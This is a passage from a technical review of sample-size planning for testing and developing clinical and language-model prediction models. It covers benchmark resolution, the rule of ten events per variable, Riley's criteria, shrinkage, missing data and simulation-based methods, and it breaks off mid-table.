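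Many published rankings of language models rest on score gaps too small for their benchmarks to detect reliably. *PolyRoute* (2026) reports this problem with its own 322-item benchmark. Its five best fine-tuned systems were at most 2.8 points apart, but the smallest gap the benchmark could reliably detect between them was 3.6 points, at a strict 1% significance level. Shortening a large benchmark to save money also makes close models harder to separate. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that 50 random questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, could reliably separate models only if they were at least about 6 points apart. With 100 random questions, the minimum gap was about 4.4 points. Choosing questions strategically instead of randomly reduced the minimum gap to about 4 points with 50 questions, but helped less with 100.

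*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that even a large test can be too small to separate closely ranked models. On the full MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised this to six. On another leaderboard, pairing the models' results on each question typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15.

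Kotawala also warns of an easy mistake in planning. A paired test needs 1,028 questions to tell an accuracy of 65% from one of 60% when the correlation between the two models' results is 0.3. Several popular calculators handle only separate test sets and return the size for each one. Users who multiply that size by one minus the correlation get 515, about half of what they need.

### Rare errors and rare classes

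Some classifiers must almost never be wrong, and then even a perfect test result proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A classifier that makes no errors in 300 cases could therefore still have an error rate of 1%. Demonstrating a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without an error. (The intervals in the table above are slightly wider, because they guard against error in both directions.)

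A team that plans for zero errors also runs a considerable risk that an adequate classifier will fail the test. Suppose the team needs to show an error rate below 1%, and the true rate is 0.5%. The classifier has only a 22% chance of classifying 300 cases without an error, and a single error raises the upper limit on its error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

When the class is rare, finding enough cases is the main difficulty. If 3% of the hospital's patients had the complication, a test with 139 such cases would need about 4,600 patients instead of 463. The team could save effort by collecting patients with the complication from old records and adding a sample of patients without it. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity would still be valid if both groups were representative.

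The positive predictive value, the share of patients with a positive prediction who really have the complication, depends on the complication rate as well as on sensitivity and specificity. In the invented test, it was 42 out of 63, or 67%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a complication rate of 3%, it would be 13%. Beleites and colleagues could not report predictive values because they had deliberately measured similar numbers of each cell type. Predictive values can also require larger tests. According to a formula from Whittle and colleagues, the hospital would need nearly 1,100 patients to estimate a positive predictive value of 67% with an interval 10 points wide.

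There are usually plenty of test cases for estimating specificity, but with more than two classes it can make a classifier look better than it is. With five cell types, random guessing gave a sensitivity of only about 0.20 but specificities of 0.77 to 0.85. The specificity for a breast cancer line also rises if the test includes more red blood cells, which are easy to tell apart from cancer cells, even though the classifier is no better at the difficult distinctions.

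### Testing predicted risks

If doctors will use the predicted risks themselves, the test set has to be large enough to check those too. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* sets out a calculation for external validation, which means testing a finished model on a new dataset. The team chooses how wide an interval it can accept for each measure of performance, calculates the sample size for each, and takes the largest. The paper's example is again the covid-19 model, with an outcome that affects 43% of patients:

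| Measure | Expected value | Target width of 95% interval | Patients needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 0.22 | 423 |
| c-statistic | 0.77 | 0.1 | 347 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.3 | 949 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients, of whom about 408 will deteriorate. If 5% of patients are likely to have missing data, it should recruit 999.

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number the model predicted. Estimating it requires a sample of (1 − φ)/(φ × SE²) patients, where φ is the share of patients with the outcome and SE is the target standard error of the ratio's logarithm. At the hospital's 30% complication rate, the same target width would require about 745 patients. If the hospital's model has the same c-statistic of 0.77, the formula for the c-statistic, which also uses φ, gives about 405 patients.

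The calibration slope is harder to plan for because the number of patients needed depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. Suppose the model correctly identifies the hospital's two risk groups, with risks of 10% and 70%. The slope compares the observed difference in log-odds between the groups with the predicted difference. The team needs about 570 patients to estimate it with an interval 0.3 wide. If the predicted risks are 20% and 50% instead, the overall rate is still 30%, but the groups are closer together and the team needs about 1,900 patients.

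An earlier, simpler rule comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. In the covid-19 example, 100 such patients would leave the calibration curve uncertain by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of its range. The uncertainty would fall to 15 to 20 points with 200 and to 5 to 15 points with the calculated 408. Narrowing the target width for the slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would more than double the study to 2,137 patients for only a small improvement in the curve. The calculated size looks like a sensible compromise here, though the target widths remain a matter of judgement.

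Whittle and colleagues extended the calculation to sensitivity, specificity and similar measures. They warn that the simple formulas become unreliable when a measure is near 100%, as one of their own results shows. With a risk threshold of 10%, they expect the covid-19 model to have a sensitivity of 98.8%, and the formula gives a sample size of only 42 patients, 19 of whom deteriorate. Even if the model caught all 19, Wilson's interval would run from 83% to 100%, much wider than the target of 10 points. This does little harm in practice if the team also makes the sample large enough to estimate the calibration slope, which takes far more patients.

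### Finding the size by resampling

The formulas need assumptions about the distribution of predicted risks, which may be hard to justify for a complicated model. Goldenholz, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Size Analysis for Machine Learning Clinical Validation Studies*, avoid them by resampling existing data. Their method works with any model that produces predictions:

1. Choose the measures of performance. They used the calibration slope, the c-statistic (or its equivalent for survival times) and a measure of whether the average prediction is right.
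2. Set limits on imprecision and bias. They required a confidence interval no wider than half the true value, and an average error below 5%.
3. Set how often the interval must contain the true value, for which they recommend 95%.
4. Draw many samples of a given size from the existing data, with replacement. Resample each one to get its confidence interval, and widen the intervals if they miss the true value too often. Then repeat with larger samples.
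5. Take the smallest size at which every measure meets every requirement.

These steps use an estimate from the whole dataset as the true value. The method gave a sample size of 1,500 patients for a model that predicts life expectancy from brain activity during sleep, 150 patients with the outcome for a covid-19 model, and 40 patients for a neural network that forecasts epileptic seizures. The last number is small partly because each patient kept a diary and contributed many forecasts, with an average of about 60 seizures per patient.

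These sizes are rough because Goldenholz and colleagues tried only four for each model. Their precision requirement is also lenient. For a calibration slope of 1, it accepts an interval from 0.75 to 1.25, which includes both clear overfitting and clear underfitting. None of the sizes they tried for the covid-19 model would have met the target width of 0.3 in the table above. Interval widths shrink with the square root of the sample size, so meeting that target would take roughly 320 patients with the outcome, more than twice the number they found and much closer to the 408 from the formulas.

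The method also has to start from a large, representative dataset or a realistic simulation of one. For the life-expectancy model, the researchers resampled data from 4,070 patients and found that a validation study needs 1,500. The method is therefore useful for a team that wants to take an existing model to new hospitals, but the hospital team has no data yet and would have to simulate its patients first.

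## Formulas for the training sample: from ten events per variable to tailored calculations

The hospital team also has to choose the size of its training set before it has any data. Many medical researchers have used a rule of thumb of at least ten events for every variable in the model. An event is a patient with the outcome, or a patient without it if those are fewer. It is safer to count predictor parameters instead of variables, including any parameters the team considers but later drops. With 20 parameters and a complication rate of 30%, the rule gives 200 events, or about 670 patients.

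### Where the rule of ten came from

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from simulations in *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable* (1996), by Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues. They fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors of death to data on 673 heart patients, of whom 252 died within ten years, and treated its coefficients as the true values. Then they drew artificial samples of 673 patients at six levels of deaths, ranging from 14 to 175, or from 2 to 25 per predictor. They drew 500 samples at each level and refitted the model to each sample.

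With ten or more deaths per predictor, the average coefficients were close to the truth. With two, the average coefficient for the number of diseased arteries was 40% too large, and the fitting procedure failed to converge in about a quarter of the samples. The problems became serious at roughly ten deaths per predictor, but even with 25, more than a fifth of the samples gave a coefficient for heart failure that was wrong by over 100%.

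Peduzzi and colleagues measured the bias and precision of the coefficients, and whether confidence intervals and significance tests were reliable, but not how well the models predicted new patients' outcomes. Jinks, Royston and Parmar (2015) object to rules of this kind for that reason in *Discrimination-based sample size calculations for multivariable prognostic models for time-to-event data*. Even if each of the hospital's 20 coefficients were right on average, their chance errors could still add up to badly overfitted predictions.

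Later simulation studies reached different conclusions about how many events per variable are needed. Vittinghoff and McCulloch, in *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable* (2007), found that bias and confidence intervals were acceptable in many situations with fewer than ten. Courvoisier and colleagues, in *Performance of logistic regression modeling* (2011), found that substantial problems can occur even with more than ten. Wynants and colleagues tested 5, 10, 20 and 50 in data from several centres and recommended at least ten in *A simulation study of sample size* (2015). Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues re-examined three earlier simulation studies of the rule in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (2016) and found that only one supported it. Other researchers have proposed 15, 20 or even 50 events per variable.

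Such a wide range suggests that the ratio omits something important. It doesn't reflect how strongly the predictors are related to the outcome, and it is the same for 200 events among 400 patients as for 200 among 20,000.

### Four criteria

*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) proposed calculating the sample size for each study from its own outcome rate, number of parameters and expected performance. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a procedure with four criteria for yes-or-no outcomes. Researchers calculate a sample size for each criterion and use the largest. The free software package pmsampsize covers three of the criteria, and a separate online calculator covers the fourth, which concerns the average error in predicted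 risks.

**Overall risk.** A model should at least get the average risk right. If φ is the share of patients with the outcome, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes

n = (1.96/0.05)² × φ(1 − φ).

This is the same binomial calculation as for a test set, and it gives 323 patients for the hospital. The margin is too wide for rare outcomes. With an outcome rate of 5%, the formula gives 73 patients, about four of whom would have the outcome.

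**Average error in predicted risks.** The team also wants each patient's predicted risk to be close to the true one. Van Smeden's group simulated many kinds of dataset and fitted a formula to the results. For p parameters and a target error e, averaged over patients and ignoring its sign, the formula is

n = exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 ln φ + 0.504 ln p − ln e)/0.544].

With a target error of 5 percentage points, the hospital needs 876 patients. Halving the target to 2.5 points would raise this to about 3,130. The formula applies to models with up to 30 parameters. As with the overall risk, 5 points is a weak target if the outcome is rare, because an error of that size is then as large as the average risk.

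Multiplying an overfitted model's coefficients by a shrinkage factor S, a number below 1, pulls its predictions back towards the average. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model that predicts death among patients with diabetes who start dialysis had a shrinkage factor of 0.903, which reduced the coefficient for smoking from 0.631 to 0.570. The factor a model needs is roughly the calibration slope it would have on new patients without shrinkage. The sample size criterion requires an S of at least 0.9. With a slope of 0.9 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of about 88%.

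The formula for n takes four steps:

1. Let LR be the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits its training set than one that gives every patient the same risk. Even p useless parameters raise LR by about p on average, so chance accounts for roughly p/LR of the apparent improvement. This suggests the approximation S ≈ 1 − p/LR, which Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie published in 1990.
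2. The Cox-Snell R² extends the share of variance explained, familiar from linear regression, to other models. Its apparent value is 1 − exp(−LR/n), so LR = −n ln(1 − apparent R²).
3. Overfitting makes the apparent R² too high. If R² is the value to expect in new patients, the apparent value is about R²/S.
4. Putting these together and solving for n gives

n = p/((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)).

If the hospital expects an R² of 0.1, it needs 20/(−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.1/0.9)) = 1,698 patients. The target slope of 0.9 is an average across models, so a model trained on a single sample of this size can easily have a lower slope.

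Shrinking the coefficients afterwards is not a reliable substitute for collecting enough patients, and it is least reliable when overfitting is most severe. The team has to estimate the shrinkage factor from the same small dataset. Riley and colleagues point out that when a model's apparent performance is excellent by chance, the estimated factor usually shrinks the coefficients too little.

**Optimism in model fit.** The last criterion uses Nagelkerke's R², which is the Cox-Snell R² divided by the highest value it could take. The apparent value should exceed the true one by no more than 0.05. Since the apparent Cox-Snell value is about R²/S, this means

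S = R²/(R² + 0.05 × max R²),

and the team puts this S into the shrinkage formula. For the hospital, max R² is 0.705, so S is 0.74 and n is 528. This criterion is stricter than a shrinkage factor of 0.9 only if R² is more than 45% of its maximum, which would take a very good model. In practice, as Shamsutdinova and colleagues note, the shrinkage criterion usually gives the largest sample size.

### Choosing R² before there are data

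The shrinkage formula contains no outcome rate, but the outcome rate limits how high R² can be. A perfect model would give every actual outcome a probability of 1, which makes its log-likelihood zero. LR then depends only on how badly the constant-risk model fits, and the maximum works out as

max R² = 1 − exp(2[φ ln φ + (1 − φ) ln(1 − φ)]).

The rarer the outcome, the better the constant-risk model fits, which leaves less for the predictors to explain. An R² of 0.05 therefore means a weak model if 30% of patients have the outcome, but a respectable one if 1% do.

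The best source for R² is an earlier model of the same outcome in similar patients. If researchers tested that model on new patients, the team can use the R² from that test directly. If the only published value comes from the model's own training data, the team should multiply it by the shrinkage factor to remove the optimism. Many papers report only a c-statistic, which the team can convert into an R² if it also knows the outcome rate. When a new model adds predictors to an old one, the old model's R² is a cautious, low estimate of the new model's.

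With nothing to go on, the team can follow Riley and colleagues, who in one example assume that the model will reach 15% of the maximum. Applying this assumption to a model with 20 parameters shows why no single number of events per parameter could work:

| Outcome rate | Max R² | Assumed R² | Patients needed | Events per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.016 | 11,200 | 6 |
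| 5% | 0.33 | 0.049 | 3,560 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.072 | 2,410 | 12 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.106 | 1,600 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.113 | 1,500 | 37 |

The rule of ten is about right for outcome rates between 5% and 10%, slightly too strict for rarer outcomes and much too lenient for common ones. The number of events needed also depends on how well the model predicts the outcome. In the 2019 paper, a model for diagnosing Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, needed 4.8 events per parameter, while a model for predicting repeat blood clots needed 23.

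The example with the 15% assumption is about pre-eclampsia, a complication that affects about 5% of pregnancies. An existing model had 13 parameters and a c-statistic of 0.71, and researchers wanted to add blood markers and ultrasound measurements. For 30 parameters and an R² of 0.05, the shrinkage criterion requires 5,249 women, of whom 263 would develop pre-eclampsia. The criterion for average error requires only 544. If recruiting 5,249 women is impractical, the researchers can cut the model to 20 parameters, which lowers the number to 3,500.

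### The hospital's sample size

The hospital's assumed R² of 0.1 is about 14% of the maximum, so it is close to this default. The table shows what happens if the true value is half or twice as large:

| Criterion | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.1 | R² = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall risk | 323 | 323 | 323 |
| Average error in predicted risks | 876 | 876 | 876 |
| Shrinkage | 3,500 | 1,698 | 796 |
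| Optimism in model fit | 543 | 528 | 498 |
| Patients needed | 3,500 | 1,698 | 876 |
| Events per parameter | 52.5 | 25.5 | 13.1 |

The team therefore needs 1,698 patients, about 509 of whom will have the complication. All of these patients are for training, so a separate test set would require more. By the same formula, the 670 patients from the rule of ten would give an average calibration slope of about 0.78.

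The required sample size depends heavily on R², which the team has to guess. The three values of R² correspond to c-statistics of roughly 0.64, 0.70 and 0.78, and few teams could say in advance which of these their model will reach. Guessing too high is the more harmful mistake. If the team planned for an R² of 0.2 and recruited 876 patients, the expected slope would be about 0.82 if the true value was 0.1, and about 0.69 if it was 0.05. Guessing too low means recruiting more patients than necessary, which takes more money and time but produces a better model.

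The team has more control over the number of parameters. The sample size from the shrinkage formula is proportional to p, so with 10 parameters and an R² of 0.1 the hospital would need 849 patients. A team that already has its data can use the formula in reverse to find how many parameters its model can have, which for 849 patients and the same R² is 10. It has to choose them without checking how they relate to the outcome in that data, because every predictor it tries adds to the risk of fitting noise, including those it rejects.

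### When the predictors are strong

According to the shrinkage formula, strong models need few patients. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, show that it takes this too far. They generated data from known models, fitted logistic regressions to training sets of the size the formula gave, and measured the calibration slope on 100,000 new cases. One of their settings matches the hospital's, with 20 predictors and an outcome rate of 30%:

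| c-statistic | Size from formula | Median slope | Corrected size | Median slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 1,650 | 0.885 | 1,990 | 0.903 |
| 0.75 | 1,030 | 0.874 | 1,360 | 0.900 |
| 0.80 | 690 | 0.849 | 1,030 | 0.896 |
| 0.85 | 480 | 0.819 | 820 | 0.891 |
| 0.90 | 340 | 0.763 | 680 | 0.875 |

The error comes from the approximation S ≈ 1 − p/LR, which works well if all patients carry similar amounts of information about the coefficients. In logistic regression, a patient with risk π has a weight of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but only about 0.02 at a risk of 2%. A strong model predicts risks closer to 0% or 100% for many patients, so the weights become very unequal and the approximation overestimates the slope.

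To correct for this, Pavlou and colleagues use a lower c-statistic in the formula. They simulate a large dataset with the expected c-statistic and outcome rate, and fit Fisher's linear discriminant to it. When the classes are well separated, its coefficients are smaller than the true logistic ones, by an amount that corresponds to the error in the formula. They then enter the c-statistic implied by these smaller coefficients into the formula. In the hospital's setting, this lowers an expected c-statistic of 0.80 to 0.75, and one of 0.90 to 0.80.

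The correction adds 330 to 340 patients in every row of the table, which increases the sample by a fifth at a c-statistic of 0.70 and doubles it at 0.90. The hospital expects a c-statistic of about 0.70, so it would plan for roughly 2,000 patients instead of 1,698. The method is a heuristic, and at 0.90 the corrected sample is still slightly too small.

The criterion for average error gives some protection here, because it requires 876 patients for the hospital however strong its model is. That is more than the corrected size for c-statistics of 0.85 and above. But pmsampsize omits this criterion, so a team that relies on the software alone could end up with far too few patients.

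Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, found the same problem with a different standard. They searched for the smallest training set that gave an average slope of at least 0.90 and no more than a 20% chance of a slope below 0.80. Their models had ten predictors and outcome rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The sample size from pmsampsize was slightly larger than needed at a c-statistic of 0.70, but 41% to 47% too small at 0.90 (for example, 366 patients when 693 were needed). The results hardly changed when the predictors were skewed or yes/no, or when only three of the ten carried any information.

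They suggest that the cause is near-separation, where a linear rule divides the training cases almost perfectly, but this can't be the whole explanation. At the sizes from pmsampsize, they saw warning signs of near-separation in 20% to 50% of models with a c-statistic of 0.90 and in almost none at 0.80 or below. Yet the formula was already 11% to 22% short at 0.80. At 0.90, the warnings were most common for the 5% outcome rate, where the shortfall was smallest. Unequal weights explain the results better, because the weights become gradually more unequal as the c-statistic rises, even without near-separation.

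Liang and colleagues also tried the formula on a public stroke dataset. For 15 parameters, an outcome rate of 4.9% and a c-statistic of 0.85, it gave a sample size of 1,492 patients. A logistic regression trained on a sample of that size had an estimated calibration slope of 0.80, well below the target of 0.9. Ridge regression, a form of shrinkage, brought the slope to 1.01 on the same data. The c-statistic was almost identical for the two models, so having too few patients distorted the predicted risks but not their ranking.

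### The kind of model

The shrinkage formula is for ordinary logistic regression, which has no penalty to shrink large coefficients. If the team plans to use a penalty, the formula may overestimate the number of patients needed. In one of Pavlou's simulations, with ten predictors, an outcome rate of 10% and a c-statistic of 0.70, a model without shrinkage needed 2,460 patients for an 80% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. With shrinkage, about 2,000 were enough. The saving was much smaller for models with few predictors, because the estimated shrinkage factor varied widely from one training set to the next. Pavlou and colleagues therefore advise calculating the sample size as if there were no shrinkage, then using shrinkage anyway unless the model is very small.

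The formula also assumes that the model's form is suitable. Suppose the risk of the complication is high for both the youngest and the oldest patients, but the hospital's model has a single coefficient for age. Adding patients will not let the model fit this pattern. The team has to include a curve for age, and the extra coefficients count towards the 20. Random forests and other flexible methods fit such shapes automatically, but they can need many more patients, and the formula does not apply to them.

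### Missing values

All four criteria assume that the team knows every predictor for every patient, which is seldom true of hospital records. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing values in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*. For ten predictors and an outcome rate of 20%, pmsampsize gave a sample size of 897 patients. They simulated training sets of that size, deleted values so that 10% to 60% of patients had at least one missing, and filled in the missing values in several ways. The median slope was close to 0.9 with complete data and fell as more values went missing. It fell most when they instead dropped every patient with a missing value. The models did worse still if patients also had missing values when doctors used the model.

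For teams that can't run their own simulation, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the sample size by 1 − π, where π is the share of patients with any missing predictor. If a fifth of the hospital's patients were missing at least one predictor, the corrected size would rise from about 2,000 to about 2,500.

That adjustment gives exactly the right number of patients if the team drops incomplete records, because 2,000 complete ones would remain. It can be more than necessary if the team uses imputation, which means estimating each missing value from the patient's other data, because a record with 19 of 20 predictors known still contains a lot of information. With 40% of patients incomplete, the rule adds 67%, but in the simulations 25% more patients were enough to reduce the loss in the c-statistic to about what it was with complete data. Stable calibration required more patients. With 60%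 incomplete, models based on multiple imputation (which fills each gap several times to reflect the uncertainty) needed twice the original sample before their calibration slopes were as reliable as with complete data.

Martin and colleagues also studied a realistic case, a model of deaths in intensive care with 21 parameters and 22% missingness. The formula gave a sample size of 2,836 patients. At that size, the median slope was 0.89 with complete data, 0.88 or 0.89 with imputation, and 0.85 when they dropped patients with incomplete data. At this level of missingness, how a team handles missing data can matter more than how much is missing.

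## Simulating the study before collecting data

The shrinkage formula and its correction are designed to give a calibration slope of 0.9 on average, but the hospital team will have only one training set. Suppose 100 hospitals with identical populations each recruited 2,000 patients and fitted the same 20-parameter model. Judging by the simulations of Pavlou and colleagues, the average slope would be 0.90, but about 20 of the hospitals would get a slope below 0.85, including two or three below 0.78. These low slopes would occur because the hospitals had, by chance, recruited patients in whom the predictors looked more informative than they are.

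### Average performance and assurance

Let M(D) be the true performance of the model trained on a set D of n patients, and let M* be the performance the team wants. In these terms, the two planning targets of Shamsutdinova and colleagues are as follows, with the mean and the probability covering all the training sets of size n that the team might draw:

- Mean criterion: find the smallest n for which E[M(D)] > M*.
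- Assurance criterion: find the smallest n for which P(M(D) > M*) ≥ γ, where γ is usually 80%.

With γ at 80%, the 20th percentile of M(D) has to reach M*, not just the mean.

A calibration slope can be too high or too low, so Pavlou and colleagues define the probability of acceptable performance as the chance that a single training set produces a model with a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. They simulated models with 4 to 28 predictors, an outcome rate of 10% and a c-statistic of 0.70, each trained on just enough patients for a median slope of 0.9. The probability of an acceptable slope was about 80% with 20 predictors, 73% with 12 and only 54% with four. To reach 80%, models with four predictors needed 2.7 times as many patients, while those with 18 or more needed hardly any extra.

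Small models do badly here because the mean criterion gives them small samples. Chance errors in the coefficients lower the average slope, and a model with few predictors has few such errors, so it needs few patients to reach 0.9. But a sample can also make all the effects together look too strong or too weak. That error moves the slope of a single model up or down, and only more patients reduce it. Pavlou and colleagues approximate the variance of the slope s as

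Var(s) ≈ E(s)²/(2φ(1 − φ)n z²) + 2E(s)²/(n − 2),

where φ is the outcome rate and z is the value at which Φ(z) equals the c-statistic. The number of predictors does not appear, so for a given average slope the variance depends on n. With the hospital's outcome rate of 30% and a c-statistic of 0.70, their results and this approximation give:

| Predictors | Patients from the shrinkage formula | Chance of an acceptable slope | Patients for an 80% chance |
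| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 410 | about 60% | 877 |
| 10 | 820 | about 65% | 1,147 |
| 20 | 1,650 | about 70% | 2,002 |

With 20 parameters, the hospital therefore needs about 2,000 patients under this criterion, the same as under the corrected formula for the average slope. That agreement depends on the lower limit of 0.85. With 2,002 patients, the chance of a slope above 0.9 is about one half, and raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 3,500 patients.

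Shrinkage helps less than its effect on the median slope suggests. Pavlou and colleagues estimated a shrinkage factor for each model by refitting it to 200 resampled versions of its training set. This brought the median slope close to 1, but the factors were unreliable in small samples. With six predictors and enough patients for a median slope of 0.9, shrinkage raised the probability of an acceptable slope only from 60% to 65%. With fewer than ten predictors, the probability stayed below 80%.

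They also tested the method on records of 16,679 heart-valve operations, after which 7% of the patients died in hospital. For 11 predictors and a c-statistic of 0.73, their simulations gave 2,250 patients for a median slope of 0.9 and 2,740 for an 80% chance of an acceptable slope. They drew 200 training sets of each size from the records and tested each model on the remaining patients. The models about met both targets, although the simulations had assumed independent, normally distributed predictors and the real ones included both yes/no and continuous measurements.

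### The procedure

Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, set out a simulation procedure that works for any type of model and any measure of performance. Slightly condensed, the steps are:

1. List every candidate predictor, including those that may later drop out of the model.
2. Decide how the predictors vary and how they correlate, ideally from existing data on similar patients. Without such data, treat them as independent.
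3. Write down a reference model, an equation that gives each simulated patient's true risk. Take the relative sizes of its coefficients from earlier models or, failing that, standardise the predictors and weight them equally. Then adjust the intercept and multiply the coefficients by a common factor until the outcome rate and c-statistic match what the team expects.
4. Generate a population of at least 100,000 patients. Calculate each patient's true risk and draw the outcome at random with that probability.
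5. Generate a training set of n patients in the same way.
6. Fit the planned model to the training set, including any feature selection, tuning or other step in the planned analysis.
7. Measure the model's performance on the whole simulated population, which is large enough to make chance errors in the test negligible.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 about 1,000 times. Calculate the average performance and the share of models that are acceptable.
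9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 with other values of n, and take the smallest that meets the criterion.

If nobody knows whether a predictor helps predict the outcome, the cautious choice is to treat it as noise by setting its coefficient to zero in the reference model.

Pavlou and colleagues offer a simple version of this procedure in their free software package samplesizedev. Its default population has independent, normally distributed predictors with equal coefficients, so the user needs to supply only the outcome rate, the c-statistic and the number of predictors. Finding the sample size usually takes one to three minutes on a laptop.

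### An example with several types of model

Riley and colleagues applied their framework to women who already have pre-eclampsia, 68% of whom go on to have an adverse outcome. The planned model had nine predictors, such as blood pressure and gestational age, and ten parameters. The reference model had a c-statistic of 0.76, and the predictor values came from a large synthetic copy of an earlier study's data. For these inputs, pmsampsize gives a sample size of 456 women. Riley and colleagues simulated 1,000 training sets of that size and 1,000 of only 75 women. In the table, the brackets give the range that contained 95% of the slopes:

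| Method | Average slope, 75 women | Average slope, 456 women | Chance of slope 0.85–1.15, 75 women | Chance of slope 0.85–1.15, 456 women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.45 (0.17–0.83) | 0.89 (0.69–1.14) | 2% | 57% |
| Ridge regression | 1.80 (0.34–7.15) | 1.10 (0.82–1.50) | 21% | 62% |
| Lasso | 0.95 (0–3.18) | 0.99 (0.76–1.33) | 18% | 75% |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.97 (0.60–1.42) | 1.63 (1.26–2.09) | 57% | 0% |
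| Random forest, deep trees | 0.56 (0.33–0.75) | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 0% | 0% |
| Boosted deep trees | 0.18 (0.07–0.24) | 0.22 (0.19–0.25) | 0% | 0% |

The lasso shrinks coefficients and can set some to exactly zero. Boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

With 456 women, ordinary logistic regression had an average slope of 0.89, which is about what the formula is meant to produce. But a team that recruited that many women would have had only a 57% chance of an acceptable slope. An average can be misleading. With 75 women, the lasso's average slope was nearly ideal, yet some of its models had slopes near 0 and others had slopes above 3. A Bayesian version of ridge regression had a 70% chance of an acceptable slope with 456 women and needed about 1,000 women to reach 90%.

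For random forests with shallow trees, more data made the slope worse. A slope above 1 means predicted risks are too close to the average, which is typical of a model that is too simple. Overfitting probably cancelled this out with 75 women, but less so with 456. The forests still improved, with their average c-statistic rising from 0.68 to 0.72. A team that looked only at the slope would have chosen the smaller sample, so it makes sense to check at least one other measure and to avoid search methods that assume performance always improves with sample size.

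These results are not a fair general comparison of regression and trees. The reference model was a logistic regression without interactions between predictors, so the trees had no complicated patterns to find. The boosted trees were also unusually deep, which encourages overfitting. A team that plans to use trees because it expects interactions should include some in the reference model.

The predicted risks of individual women varied far more than you would expect from the averages. When ordinary logistic regression was trained on 456 women, 95% of the estimates for the same woman fell within a range that averaged 25 percentage points wide. With 75 women, the range averaged 66 points. Such a model has been proposed for deciding whether to transfer women to a specialist unit, with transfer if their predicted risk is at least 50%. The prediction for a woman with a true risk of 55% could easily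 fall on either side of that threshold, depending on which 456 women the researchers happened to recruit. Riley and colleagues warn that stable predictions for individuals, and for smaller groups such as ethnic minorities, may need the largest samples.

Looking only at the transfer decision makes small samples seem better than they are. Net benefit measures the value of such decisions. At a threshold of 50%, it is the share of all women whom the model correctly transfers minus the share whom it transfers needlessly. Perfect knowledge of the reference model gives a net benefit of 0.41. Transferring every woman, without any model, gives 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which is 88% of that maximum, so a target such as "90% of the maximum" would be very easy to meet here. Ordinary logistic regression achieved 98% of the maximum on average with 456 women and 88% with 75, so the models trained on 75 women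 were on average no better than transferring everybody. When Riley and colleagues added ten useless predictors, the net benefit of Bayesian ridge regression with 75 women fell from 0.37 to 0.34, below that of transferring everybody.

### Making the search faster

Fitting 1,000 ridge or lasso models at a single sample size took Riley and colleagues about ten minutes in the statistical software R and 45 minutes in Stata. For logistic regression, they suggest a shortcut that avoids fitting the models. In large samples, the estimated coefficients vary around the true ones roughly according to a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix I⁻¹/n, where n is the sample size and I is the average information one patient provides about the coefficients. The team can calculate I once from the simulated population, then draw 1,000 sets of coefficients for any n.

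The shortcut was too optimistic in the pre-eclampsia example, but only slightly in the larger sample. With 456 women, it gave a 65% chance of an acceptable slope, compared with 57% in the full simulation. With 75 women, it gave an average slope of 0.57 instead of 0.45. The shortcut is most useful for narrowing down the candidates before a full simulation.

Shamsutdinova and colleagues used a different approach in pmsims, a package that works with any model the user can write code for. The user states what performance the model would reach with unlimited data and how far below that it may fall, which sets the target M*. The package adjusts its simulated population to match the stated performance with unlimited data, then trains models on datasets of different sizes. At each size, it estimates the 20th percentile of performance. These percentiles form a learning curve when plotted against n,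 and the required sample size is where the curve crosses M*.

To find that point with few simulations, the package fits a Gaussian process to the results, a statistical model that draws a smooth curve through noisy points and estimates the curve's uncertainty at every n. The package can then run most of the remaining simulations at sizes near the likely crossing. The developers recommend the assurance criterion over the mean in the documentation for pmsims 0.5.0, the first public release. Their example, a logistic regression with 15 predictors, uses 1,000 simulated repetitions in total, the number that Riley and colleagues recommend for a single sample size.

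### Why the answers disagree

Shamsutdinova and colleagues compared pmsims with other methods on three cases, modelled on real datasets. The last two columns give the sample size for an 80% chance that a logistic regression has a slope of at least 0.9:

| Case | Outcome rate | Predictors | c-statistic | pmsims | samplesizedev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.3% | 10 | 0.82 | 3,510 | 940 |
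| 2 | 11% | 44 | 0.86 | 4,198 | 5,047 |
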